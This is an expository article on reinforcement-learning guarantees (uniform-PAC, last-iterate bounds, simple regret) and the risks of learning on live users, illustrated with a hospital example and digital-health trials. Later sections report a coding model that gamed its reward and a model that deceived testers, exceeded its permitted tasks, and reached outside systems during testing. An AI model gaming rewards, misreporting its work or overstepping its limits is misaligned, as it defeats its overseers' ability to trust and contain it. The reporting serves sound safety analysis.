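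Neither a PAC bound nor a regret bound implies the uniform criterion. A PAC bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a single tolerance implies a regret of order $T^{2/3}$ at only one particular $T$, and an algorithm that meets the bound can still lose $\varepsilon/2$ in every later episode. An algorithm with an optimal regret bound may still make infinitely many mistakes. Dann and colleagues built an algorithm called UBEV that meets the uniform criterion, and its number of mistakes grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for small tolerances.

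Uniform-PAC still doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. An algorithm can satisfy it and run a very poor policy in episode ten million, as long as such episodes are few in total.

### Why an optimistic algorithm returns to worse actions

One standard family of algorithms normally still makes mistakes late in learning. This is easiest to see in a bandit, a task in which each episode is one choice among fixed options. Suppose the hospital has two treatments with success rates of 80% and 70%, so using the worse one means a gap of 0.10.

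An upper-confidence-bound algorithm gives each treatment a score and uses the one with the highest. The score is the observed success rate plus a bonus for uncertainty, typically

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2t^2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of the current patient and $n$ is how often the algorithm has used that treatment. This is optimism in its plainest form. While the worse treatment goes unused, its $n$ stays the same but $\log t$ keeps growing. Its score therefore creeps upwards until it passes the score of the better treatment, and the algorithm tries it again.

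If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the observed rates equal the true ones, the algorithm gives the worse treatment to about 990 of the first 10,000 patients, 2,800 of the first million and 4,000 of the first 100 million. It returns to the worse treatment very rarely by then, but it never stops doing so. With real patients, 4,000 results would put the worse treatment about fourteen standard errors below the better one, so a statistician would have abandoned it long before.

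The algorithm keeps returning to the treatment that looks worse because an algorithm that drops a treatment permanently might drop the better one after a run of bad luck. If the chance of that were 5%, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 successes per patient, or 500,000 over 100 million patients, compared with about 400 for the algorithm that keeps returning. The true chance is probably far below 5%, because the confidence bounds are conservative, but any fixed chance above zero makes expected regret grow in proportion to $T$.

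Dann and colleagues formalized this reasoning by proving that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small tolerances and expected regret that grows more slowly than $T$ on all two-option bandits with success-or-failure rewards. Designers have to choose between keeping average regret low across all runs and ensuring that mistakes eventually stop in most runs. The same $\log T$ term appears in UCRL2 and UCBVI, two well-known optimistic algorithms for tasks with several steps, and causes them to try every action in every state infinitely often.

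### A guarantee for every round

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a criterion that does apply to individual episodes. An algorithm satisfies it if

$$P\big(\Delta_t \le F(\delta,t) \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $F$ combines powers of $1/t$ and $\log t$. If $F$ shrinks with $t$, a policy as bad as the early ones can't return late in learning.

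The best possible rate for a bound on the gap is about $t^{-1/2}$. If the gap always stayed below a function that shrank faster, the gaps would sum to less than the known lower bound on regret. A guarantee at this rate implies the older ones. If the gap is at most $c/\sqrt{t}$, it can exceed $\varepsilon$ only while $t$ is below $c^2/\varepsilon^2$, which gives uniform-PAC, and the regret is at most $2c\sqrt{T}$. The guarantee cannot imply a good bound on expected regret at all times, because the 2017 theorem shows that no uniform-PAC algorithm can have one.

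The upper-confidence-bound algorithm fails the criterion because of its endless returns. Liu and colleagues also examined lil'UCB, an optimistic algorithm without the $\log t$ term. Its bonus depends only on how often it has used the option:

$$U(n) = \sqrt{\frac{\log\log n + \log(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In a two-option bandit with no randomness, lil'UCB stops using the worse option after a finite number of tries, but the last try can come very late. For small differences $\Delta$ between the options, some late round $t$ provably has a gap of at least order $t^{-1/4}$.

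The proof concerns the last time the algorithm uses the worse option. One more use would bring that option's bonus below $\Delta$, so the bonus exceeds $\Delta$ by at most an amount of order $\Delta^2$. For the worse option to have the higher score, the better option's bonus must be smaller than this excess. Bonuses fall roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the algorithm must already have used the better option about $1/\Delta^4$ times. The round number $t$ is therefore at least of order $\Delta^{-4}$, so the gap $\Delta$ is at least of order $t^{-1/4}$. At round one million, $t^{-1/4}$ is 0.032 and $t^{-1/2}$ is 0.001. Liu and colleagues leave open whether lil'UCB satisfies the criterion with some slower rate.

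Elimination algorithms do achieve the $t^{-1/2}$ rate. Successive elimination uses the remaining options in rotation. When the upper confidence limit of one option falls below the lower limit of another, the algorithm drops the worse option for good. With $K$ options and probability at least $1-\delta$, every option still in use at round $t$ has a gap of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{14K\log(4Kt^2/\delta)}{t}}.$$

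Applying the formulas of Liu and colleagues to the hospital's two treatments, again with $\delta = 0.05$ and no noise, gives these figures:

| Algorithm | Patients given the worse treatment | Last use of the worse treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound with $\log t$ | 990 of the first 10,000; 4,000 of the first 100 million | Never |
| lil'UCB | At most 1,400 | After patient 145,000 |
| Successive elimination | About 4,400 | Around patient 8,700 |

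Elimination gives the worse treatment to more patients than lil'UCB does, but all of them come early. Patient 50,000 is therefore better off with elimination, while someone among the first few thousand is better off with either optimistic algorithm. Liu and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret than the others at first and higher regret later. In this example, the standard algorithm's total regret doesn't exceed elimination's until roughly half a billion patients. The new guarantee therefore matters mainly to a user who cares when mistakes happen, since one who cares only about the total may prefer an optimistic algorithm for a very long time.

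### Tasks with several steps

In a bandit, the algorithm can test each option directly. A problem with several steps has far too many policies to test one by one. The earlier example, with ten states, two actions and ten steps, has $2^{100}$ policies.

Liu and colleagues avoid testing them one by one. Their algorithm works in phases and assumes that the learner knows the reward function but not how the states change. In each phase it ignores the real reward and favours whichever remaining policy leads to the least explored states and actions. From these data it estimates the transition probabilities, computes the value of every remaining policy, and drops those that are clearly worse than the best. With high probability, the gap in episode $t$ is then at most of order

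$$\sqrt{\frac{S^3AH^5}{t}}\;\log\frac{tSAH}{\delta}.$$

This bound has the right dependence on $t$, but the algorithm is impractical because it keeps an explicit list of all $A^{SH}$ policies. Liu and colleagues say that it is not computationally efficient and leave a faster method for future work. The bound also takes many episodes to become informative. In the ten-state example, even without the constant and the logarithm, it stays above the largest possible gap of 10 for the first two million episodes.

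### Last-iterate results for constrained tasks

In many applications, a policy must also respect a limit, for example that at most 10% of patients suffer a severe side effect. Researchers model these tasks as constrained Markov decision processes. The usual learning method attaches a penalty weight to the constraint, raising it when the current policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy stays within the limit. Meanwhile, it keeps updating the policy using the latest weight.

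This process can oscillate. If successive policies alternate between causing side effects in 5% and 15% of patients, the average is exactly 10%, but half of the patients receive a policy that breaks the limit. The hospital can therefore infer little about the policy it ends up with from a guarantee about the average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that existing guarantees typically hold for a mixture of policies. Deploying such a mixture takes a lot of memory and computation, so in practice users deploy a single policy, usually the last one. They prove that the last policy produced by their method converges.

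*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves such a result for a learner that must also explore an unknown task. Its algorithm damps the oscillation with a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term that discourages large penalty weights. With high probability, the final policy's reward gap and its violation of the limit are both of order $\varepsilon$, plus an error that disappears if the policy class can represent every update exactly.

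For tasks with a finite table of states, the bound on the number of episodes grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. An earlier analysis gave $\varepsilon^{-14}$, and the known lower bound is $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the bound by 64, compared with 16,384 under the earlier analysis and 4 under the lower bound. The bound also grows with the sixteenth power of the horizon. For a ten-step task and a tolerance of 0.1, it is at least $10^{16}$ episodes, so it is only of theoretical interest.

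Tran and colleagues also tested the damped method on a small artificial task, where it oscillated much less over 15,000 policy updates. They could plot the reward gap and the violation because they computed both from the task's true model, which the learner had no access to.

The user of this method chooses $\varepsilon$ before training, which determines the settings and the length of training, and the theorem covers only the final policy. The result is therefore closer to a PAC guarantee of one good policy than to the every-round guarantee of Liu and colleagues, although both guarantees are called "last-iterate". *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) illustrates the difference with a trick from game theory: run any low-regret algorithm for $T-1$ rounds, then play the average of its strategies in round $T$. This makes the last round good without improving the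 earlier ones.

### A bound fixed in advance and the gap now

Even a guarantee for every round only bounds the present gap, and the bound can be loose. In the two-treatment example, the formula for successive elimination gives a bound of 0.26 at patient 10,000, but the true gap has been zero since around patient 8,700, when the algorithm dropped the worse treatment. The hospital can see from its records that only one treatment is left, and it can conclude with 95% confidence that this is the better one, which is a much stronger conclusion than the theorem supports.

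The theorem is weaker because it has to cover every pair of treatments, including pairs whose success rates differ by only about $1/\sqrt{t}$, which no algorithm can reliably tell apart after $t$ patients. Someone could have calculated the 0.26 before the first patient arrived, and it would be the same for two equally good treatments.

Some bounds can't be calculated in advance. In *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, Zhan, Han and Zhang (2025) study an algorithm that picks options at random, with probabilities that depend on their estimated past losses. They prove that its expected gap in round $t$ falls as $1/t$. This doesn't contradict the slower $t^{-1/2}$ rate, because the result concerns a fixed task and an average over runs. The bound contains the factor $\Delta^{-8}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between the best option and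 a worse one, so a user who doesn't know $\Delta$ can't calculate the bound. The factor is 100 million for a difference of 0.10 and $10^{16}$ for a difference of 0.01.

The algorithm has to use data from its own run to bound its current optimality gap. The IPOC framework in *Policy Certificates* requires such a bound before every episode. Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm satisfying the framework's mistake-counting version is also uniform-PAC.

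## What people risk when they rely on a policy of unknown quality

A person who relies on a learning system in episode $k$ bears the gap of that episode, $\Delta_k$, however low the regret over the whole series. Deployment risk is the possibility that people depend on a policy with a large gap while nobody can tell that it is large. It arises in four situations:

- A system learns on live users, so its policy changes while people depend on it.
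- Developers freeze a policy partway through learning and release it.
- A policy that is still in training affects systems outside the training environment.
- The policy stays the same, but different kinds of cases start to arrive.

### A decision about 1,000 patients

Suppose the hospital has a new policy that it believes is equally likely to succeed with 80% or 60% of patients. Current practice succeeds with 70%. Over 1,000 patients, switching to the new policy would produce on average 100 more successes if its rate is 80%, and 100 fewer if its rate is 60%. Given the hospital's beliefs, switching has an expected gain of zero and a 50% chance of making results worse.

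So it tries the policy on 50 patients first, and 35 of them recover. That is 70%, halfway between the two possibilities, and it seems to leave the hospital where it started. In fact the result slightly favours the bad policy. Bayes' rule compares how probable the result is under each success rate:

$$\frac{P(35 \text{ of } 50 \mid 0.8)}{P(35 \text{ of } 50 \mid 0.6)} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{35}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.4}\right)^{15} \approx 0.72.$$

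The probability that the policy is the good one is therefore 0.72/1.72, or about 42%. Each failure halves the odds in its favour and each success raises them by a third, so the probability would have been 66% if 36 patients had recovered instead of 35.

The hospital now has to decide how to treat the next 1,000 patients. It can switch to the policy, stay with current practice, or test the policy on 50 more patients and switch only if at least 36 of them recover. A good policy passes this second test about 94% of the time, and a bad one about 5%. The table gives the average change in successes compared with current practice.

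| Choice for the next 1,000 patients | If the policy succeeds with 80% | If the policy succeeds with 60% | Average, given a 42% chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep current practice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch now | +100 | −100 | −16 |
| Test on 50 more, then decide | +94 | −10 | +34 |

Testing again is clearly best here, but only because the hospital holds the policy fixed during the test. The calculation also depends on the starting odds. If the hospital had started with odds of three to one in favour of the policy, it would still give the policy a 68% chance after the same 35 recoveries, and would gain on average by switching immediately.

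For this decision, the hospital only had to judge whether the new policy beats current practice. That doesn't require knowing the optimal value and is easier than measuring the optimality gap.

### Learning on live users

Researchers have run several clinical trials in which a phone app learns when to send people a prompt. One of these apps, HeartSteps, encourages people with high blood pressure to walk more. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a trial of it with 91 users. For the first week, users only wore an activity tracker. In the second week, the app sent activity suggestions with a fixed probability. After that, a learning algorithm decided five times a day whether to send one. Its reward depended on the user's step count over the next 30 minutes, and it updated its estimates for each user every night.

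The designers kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 0.2 and 0.8, because some randomness lets researchers compare sending with not sending after the trial. Even if the algorithm had identified the better choice with certainty, it would still have made the worse one in a fifth of its decisions, or about once a day. This part of the gap is deliberate, and it gives the user some worse decisions for the sake of later research.

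Nobody can verify a regret bound in such a trial, and the task may violate the bound's assumptions, so Ghosh and colleagues ask only whether the algorithm learned anything about its users. A steady trend in its estimates may have arisen by chance. To check, they simulate each user's trial 500 times with a model in which suggestions have no benefit, and rerun the algorithm on the simulated data. If similar trends often appear in these simulations, the trend in the real trial is weak evidence of learning.

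*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease. Sensors in an electric toothbrush recorded how well they brushed, and an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt. The trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each. All participants shared one policy, which the algorithm updated every Sunday. A software fault spoiled the data of seven participants, so the analysis covers 72.

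The team examined 16 combinations of circumstances and found real learning in some of them. The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening when a participant has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt doesn't help in the morning when a participant already brushes almost ideally, has received prompts about 45% of the time and opened the app the day before. The estimated benefit of a morning prompt to a participant who had been brushing poorly rose over the trial, which made the algorithm more likely to send one. But that rise was probably noise, because simulations in which the prompt had no benefit produced much the same pattern.

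These results show whether the algorithm could identify the better of two actions, but they don't measure how much brushing the participants lost while it was learning. They also came too late to help the participants. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) write in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that researchers can validate an online algorithm only after the trial ends, though during the trial they can check that the software works.

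The monitoring system for Oralytics sorted problems by severity. The most serious could harm participants or ruin the data, such as sending an unreasonable number of prompts. Less serious faults only interfered with learning. When more people joined the trial, the algorithm's requests for data exceeded a limit and returned nothing, and an automatic email alerted the engineers. Staff also noticed that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. A server had timed out too early and sent some phones a blank schedule. By spring 2024, the algorithm itself had caused no problem of the most serious kind.

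The team had also planned how the app should handle failures. The learning service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and a similar failure in January 2024 affected 24. Their phones used the last schedule they had received. When other faults occurred, the app sent a prompt with 50% probability.

These checks test whether the program carries out its policy, so a policy that sends useless prompts at an acceptable rate passes them all.

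Even a later evaluation can fail if the records are incomplete. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a HeartSteps trial in which recent step counts sometimes arrived late. The algorithm used estimates, but the true counts later overwrote them, so researchers can't reconstruct some of its decisions. In a pilot study of MiWaves, an app that helps young adults reduce their cannabis use, a bug caused the algorithm to use the wrong time of day. The developers fixed it during the study and recorded which version made each decision. Developers have less freedom to change an algorithm that works as designed but performs poorly. Trial rules typically forbid changes to its logic after the start, so that other scientists can tell which treatment the participants received.

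A trial can expose fewer people to the algorithm by using it in only one group. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Dempsey et al., 2025) describes this design in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial aimed at reducing sodium intake in people with high blood pressure. In one arm, the algorithm sends reminders when it expects the participant to open the app within 30 minutes. If the arms are otherwise alike, comparing them can show whether the algorithm helped, but not how close it came to the best policy. Opening the app is also only a proxy for eating less salt.

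Commercial systems can learn much faster. Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, which writes and edits programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company trains the model on users' reactions. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) from live use, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

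Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a new version may be worse than the last in unexpected ways, so they test it before release. They also compared versions on live users. With the later model, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These figures suggest that the later model was better, but they come from the company itself, which gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

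The same report describes two ways the model raised its reward without serving users better. The company discarded training examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some users got questions when they needed code, until the company noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

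### Releasing a frozen policy

A frozen policy is easier to judge than a changing one, because testers can run it as often as they like before release. But everyone receives the same policy. If it succeeds 60% of the time and current practice succeeds 70% of the time, the loss continues at the same rate until someone detects it, whereas a system that keeps learning might correct itself.

Passing a performance test is also not enough to justify releasing a model. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted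 tasks.

The model had improved in other respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Neither news report gives test scores, so an outsider can't judge how large the improvements or the failures were.

Even if we could measure the optimality gap, it would not reveal failures of this kind, because it compares policies only by the reward that the designers chose. Suppose the hospital rewards its program only for recoveries, and the best possible recovery rate is 80%. A policy that reaches 80% by ordering treatments that patients have refused has a gap of zero. Doctors would prefer a policy that never orders refused treatments, but if 75% of its patients recover, its gap is 0.05.

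### Training that affects outside systems

A policy can cause harm during training if it can act on outside systems, though developers usually consider this stage safe because no customer depends on the policy yet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced stricter isolation and tighter limits on network access and permissions for its research systems, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

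The owners of an outside system are in a worse position than the hospital's patients because they have not agreed to take part and gain nothing if the policy improves. A regret bound also doesn't account for harm to them unless the designers subtract that harm from the reward.

One way to examine the danger beforehand is to write a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and researchers now debate how to apply them to the most advanced AI systems.

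A safety case for a finished model can draw on tests of that model. A training run is harder to cover, because it produces a long series of policies that don't exist when the run begins, and developers will never test most of them. Its safety case therefore has to rest on conditions that hold whatever the policy does, which might include the networks the run can reach, the permissions it has and the events that stop it. Similarly, if the hospital used a pump that physically cannot deliver more than a certain dose, it could rule out an overdose from the pump without knowing the policy's success rate.

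Such an argument limits certain harms but does not show how large the optimality gap is. It also fails if any of its conditions is false. A developer who assumes that a training environment is isolated has to test that assumption against policies that become more capable during the run.

### When different cases arrive

A policy can become worse for its users even if nobody changes it. Suppose the hospital's program succeeds with 80% of patients who have a common form of a disease and 40% of those who have a rare form, while current practice succeeds with 70% of both. When one patient in ten has the rare form, the program succeeds with 76% overall and looks like an improvement. If the share rises to four in ten, its success rate falls to 64%. The program is worse than current practice whenever more than a quarter of patients have the rare form.

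The hospital can notice this shift if it records which form each patient has. If it records only recoveries, it must wait for enough failures to accumulate, and it may blame them on chance or the policy. A learning system has the same difficulty. In a simulation by Dann and colleagues, the gap rose sharply after the mix of contexts changed.

Ghosh and colleagues warn in their paper on digital health that the maker of a commercial activity tracker may change how it counts steps without telling app developers. A policy that sends a suggestion after a low count would then treat a person differently even though their behaviour hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues also note that what developers learn in one deployment may not apply to the next, because the population, technology or social setting differs.

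### Who bears the loss and what they can agree to

When a system learns on live users, the early ones bear most of the loss. In the hospital's second test, the 50 patients together give up less than one recovery on average, but they lose five if the policy is bad. Most of the benefit goes to the 950 patients who follow. Oralytics recruited about five people every two weeks, so the earliest participants received a policy based mostly on the designers' starting assumptions, while the last received one based on data from dozens of others.

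People with unusual needs can remain at a disadvantage after the early period. Dann and colleagues expect an algorithm to learn a good policy quickly for common types of patient, while its performance for unusual patients may vary much more. Pooling everyone's data can speed up learning, but it may not help everyone equally. After the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues simulated it 500 times with a shared policy and 500 times with a separate policy for each participant. Sharing raised the average brushing score from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds, a small but statistically clear difference. The score at the 25th percentile was 43.0 seconds either way, so participants near the bottom of the range gained nothing measurable.

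Anyone who agrees to rely on a policy of unknown quality accepts a risk whose size nobody can state. Participants in ordinary drug trials do something similar, since researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better. But the drug stays the same throughout such a trial, while a participant in Oralytics agreed on the first day to a policy that would change about ten times before the end. A university ethics board approved the consent procedures, and the worst likely outcome was an annoying or missing prompt. The same arrangement would be much harder to justify for a policy that set drug doses.

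After the first test, the hospital could tell the next patient that the new policy has a 42% chance of being better than current practice, and that their chance of recovery is about 68% with the new policy and 70% without it. Few real systems have two known possibilities and agreed starting odds. Operators without these can still describe the actions the algorithm may take, the limits on those actions and the treatment people would otherwise receive. A user can agree to such a procedure, although this is weaker than agreeing to a known risk.

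Operators can also bear part of the loss. For automated customer service, Dann and colleagues suggest charging less for episodes in which the provider cannot guarantee quality. A discount works for a disappointing phone call but is poor compensation for a failed treatment.

Another approach is to collect the first data with a policy that people can understand in advance. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a study of HeartSteps in which cardiac rehabilitation patients each take part for about three months. Twice a day, the app sends an activity suggestion with probability 0.5. The researchers use the data to build simulations and to set the learning algorithm's starting estimates for their next trial. Participants in the first study still receive some unhelpful suggestions, but the rule for sending them is simple and fixed.

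### The cost of holding back

Keeping a learning system away from users also does harm, which is easy to overlook because it consists of recoveries that never happen. If the new policy's true success rate is 80%, the hospital misses 100 successes per 1,000 patients by staying with current practice. A hospital that gave up after the disappointing first test would miss the 34 extra successes that a second test brings on average.

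The hospital also can't observe the gap of its current practice. Its records show that current practice succeeds with 70% of patients, but they don't show that 80% is possible. Patients already bear this gap of 0.10 and will keep bearing it as long as nobody tries anything else. Large surprises are less likely with current practice because its success rate is familiar. That makes it a good point of comparison, but it doesn't show that current practice is close to the best.

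Some of the early learning can happen in simulation. Ghosh and colleagues recommend testing candidate algorithms on a "digital twin", a simulation built from earlier data, while varying how strongly people respond and how much data goes missing. Developers can discard poor algorithms before using them on patients. But the simulation can only reproduce what is in the earlier data and the designers' assumptions.

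For some tasks, the simulation is missing the user. Jackson and colleagues say that the person directing the work is much harder to simulate than a computer running a program. Training on real users removes that source of error. They also argue that real users make it harder for a model to exploit its reward unnoticed, because people trying to finish a task notice bad results. The two Composer examples support this only partly, because the company found both problems only after the model had learned each behaviour in live use.

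How much live learning is acceptable depends largely on how bad a single episode can be and how quickly someone can reverse the damage. An unwanted suggestion to take a walk distracts the user for a moment, but HeartSteps still sends none when the phone's sensors indicate that the user may be driving. A coding assistant's bad edit may waste an hour if the programmer notices it, and do far more damage if it reaches a hospital's software. One episode with a drug may harm a patient permanently, and a good average result over the next thousand patients doesn't help that patient. Trella and colleagues note that trials involving drugs restrict which actions the algorithm may take given a patient's current condition.

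## What it costs to learn how good the best policy is

To prove which of two treatments is better, a hospital needs results from both, so it has to keep giving some patients the one that looks worse. If it only wanted as many recoveries as possible, it would give nearly every patient the treatment with the best record. Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent gives up reward to gather evidence about its optimality gap, so an algorithm that loses little reward during learning tends to gather little evidence.

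### Simple regret

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study a learner that explores a fixed set of options for $n$ rounds and then recommends one of them, $J_n$. The simple regret is the optimality gap of that recommendation,

$$r_n = \mu^{\star} - \mu_{J_n},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the expected reward of option $i$ and $\mu^{\star}$ is the highest of these. The usual regret, which they call cumulative, adds up the gaps of the options used while exploring.

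Their two examples show when each measure matters. In a trial for a severe disease, cumulative regret matters because the people who receive the worse treatment are patients who need a cure. A cosmetics company testing formulas for a skin cream finishes its tests before it sells anything, so it mainly cares about the simple regret of the formula it puts on the market.

Low cumulative regret leads to fairly low simple regret. If the learner recommends each option with a probability equal to the fraction of the $n$ rounds in which it chose that option, the expected simple regret is exactly the expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. But a learner that explores more can achieve far lower simple regret, and Bubeck and colleagues prove that keeping cumulative regret low prevents simple regret from falling at the fastest possible rates.

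Suppose that an algorithm guarantees an expected cumulative regret of at most $C\varepsilon(n)$ on every set of success-or-failure options, where $C$ may depend on the options. Take any three or more options whose success rates all differ and are all below 1. Then for some ordering of those options,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the best option and the second best, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the options. The ordering matters because an algorithm that always recommends the first option has no simple regret when the first option happens to be the best.

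The best possible guarantee on cumulative regret grows as $\ln n$. The simple regret of an algorithm that achieves this guarantee can't fall faster than $e^{-D\ln n} = n^{-D}$, a power of $n$. A learner that tries all $K$ options equally often and recommends the one with the best record has an expected simple regret of at most $\sum_i \Delta_i e^{-\Delta_i^2 \lfloor n/K \rfloor}$, which falls exponentially with $n$.

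The proof considers the case where the best option fails every time the learner tries it. The learner then sees exactly what it would see if that option were worthless, and its regret guarantee lets it try a worthless option only rarely. The best option therefore has to fail only a few times in a row, which isn't very improbable. If the worst option also fails every time, the learner can't tell the two apart, so for at least one ordering of the options it treats the best no better than the worst. The argument also needs a third option that still looks good, so the theorem requires at least three options.

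### The same conflict with two treatments

The theorem doesn't cover the choice between two treatments, but a direct calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the treatments have success rates of 80% and 70%. One schedule gives the worse treatment to only $10\ln n$ of $n$ patients, and another divides the patients equally. After either schedule, the hospital recommends the treatment with the higher observed success rate.

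With $m$ patients on the worse treatment and very many on the better one, the chance that the worse one has the higher observed success rate shrinks roughly as $e^{-m/42}$, by the normal approximation. This chance shrinks as $n^{-0.24}$, a power of $n$, when $m = 10\ln n$, but exponentially in $n$ when $m = n/2$. The constant in the exponent is slightly different in the second case because both observed success rates are then equally uncertain.

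| Patients | Lost successes, $10\ln n$ schedule | Chance of wrong choice | Lost successes, equal split | Chance of wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 3.9% | 50 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1.9% | 500 | below $10^{-21}$ |
| 100,000 | 12 | 1.0% | 5,000 | negligible |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 0.5% | 50,000 | negligible |

Under the logarithmic schedule, ten times as many patients only halves the chance of a wrong choice. With a larger multiple of $\ln n$, that chance would fall as a higher power of $n$, but still not exponentially. For these two treatments, a classical lower bound implies that an algorithm with low regret on every pair of treatments must eventually use the worse treatment at least about $36\ln n$ times.

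An adaptive algorithm can assign more patients to a treatment when its results improve, but it still assigns few to whichever treatment looks worse, and that may be the better one after a bad start. If the algorithm assigns $c\ln n$ patients to a treatment that has never worked, the 80% treatment fails on all of them with probability $0.2^{c\ln n} \approx n^{-1.6c}$, which is again a power of $n$.

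Equal exploration does better in these comparisons when $n$ is large. With many options and a moderate number of rounds, an optimistic algorithm can make the better recommendation because it soon concentrates on the promising options, while equal exploration spreads the rounds too thinly. Bubeck and colleagues observed this in simulations with 20 options. The conflict also nearly disappears if we consider only the hardest case for each $n$, where the options differ by so little that $n$ rounds barely separate them. Both approaches then have a simple regret of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The hospital faces a real choice only when the treatments differ enough for extra exploration to show which is best.

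### Algorithms that trade reward for proof

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, put a price on the evidence. Best-arm identification is the task of naming the best option, and its failure probability is the chance of naming a wrong one. They consider all tasks with $L$ options whose rewards lie within a range of length 1 and whose best option leads by at least $\Delta$. An algorithm that keeps its failure probability at or below $e^{-\varphi}/4$ on all of these tasks has, on at least one of them, a regret of at least

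$$\varphi\,\frac{L-1}{8\Delta}.$$

With two treatments and $\Delta = 0.10$, this is $1.25\varphi$. A failure probability of 1% then means losing at least 4 successes in the worst case, and one in a million means losing at least 15.5. Each tenfold reduction in the failure probability adds about 2.9 to this minimum. The minimum loss grows slowly, but an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically can't have a failure probability that falls exponentially. Zhong and colleagues also cite a result that an algorithm with asymptotically optimal regret can't guarantee a failure probability below order $1/n$.

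One algorithm has a parameter that widens or narrows its confidence intervals. Wide intervals make it explore more and identify the best option more reliably, while narrow ones keep its regret low. No value of the parameter is optimal for both goals.

*Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar setting for website tests, where a company wants to stop once it knows which of two versions is better. The algorithm stops when the confidence intervals around the two versions' averages no longer overlap, and it chooses which version to show next using intervals that are wider by a factor of $\alpha$.

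An ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm always picks the version with the higher score, which keeps the upper ends of the two intervals at about the same height. If it used the same intervals to decide when to stop, they might never separate, so the decision time would not be guaranteed. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 solves this problem, because the wide intervals keep overlapping while the narrow ones shrink and eventually separate. Until then, the better version receives at most about $\big((\alpha+1)/(\alpha-1)\big)^2$ times as many users as the worse one, which is 9 times for $\alpha = 2$ and 441 times for $\alpha = 1.1$. The main term of the regret bound is 2.25 times that of the ordinary algorithm for $\alpha = 2$, but only 1.10 times for $\alpha = 1.1$. A company that wants low regret may therefore wait much longer to learn which version is better.

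### Identification with minimal regret

Yang, Tan and Jin (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, study how to minimize a learner's regret when it must name the best option with an error probability of at most $\delta$. The learner may take as many rounds as it likes, and only the regret before it stops counts. Their motivation is clinical research, where the number of trial patients who receive a worse treatment matters more than the total number of patients.

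They prove that the expected regret is at least about

$$\ln(1/\delta)\,\sum_{i \ne 1} \frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu_1)},$$

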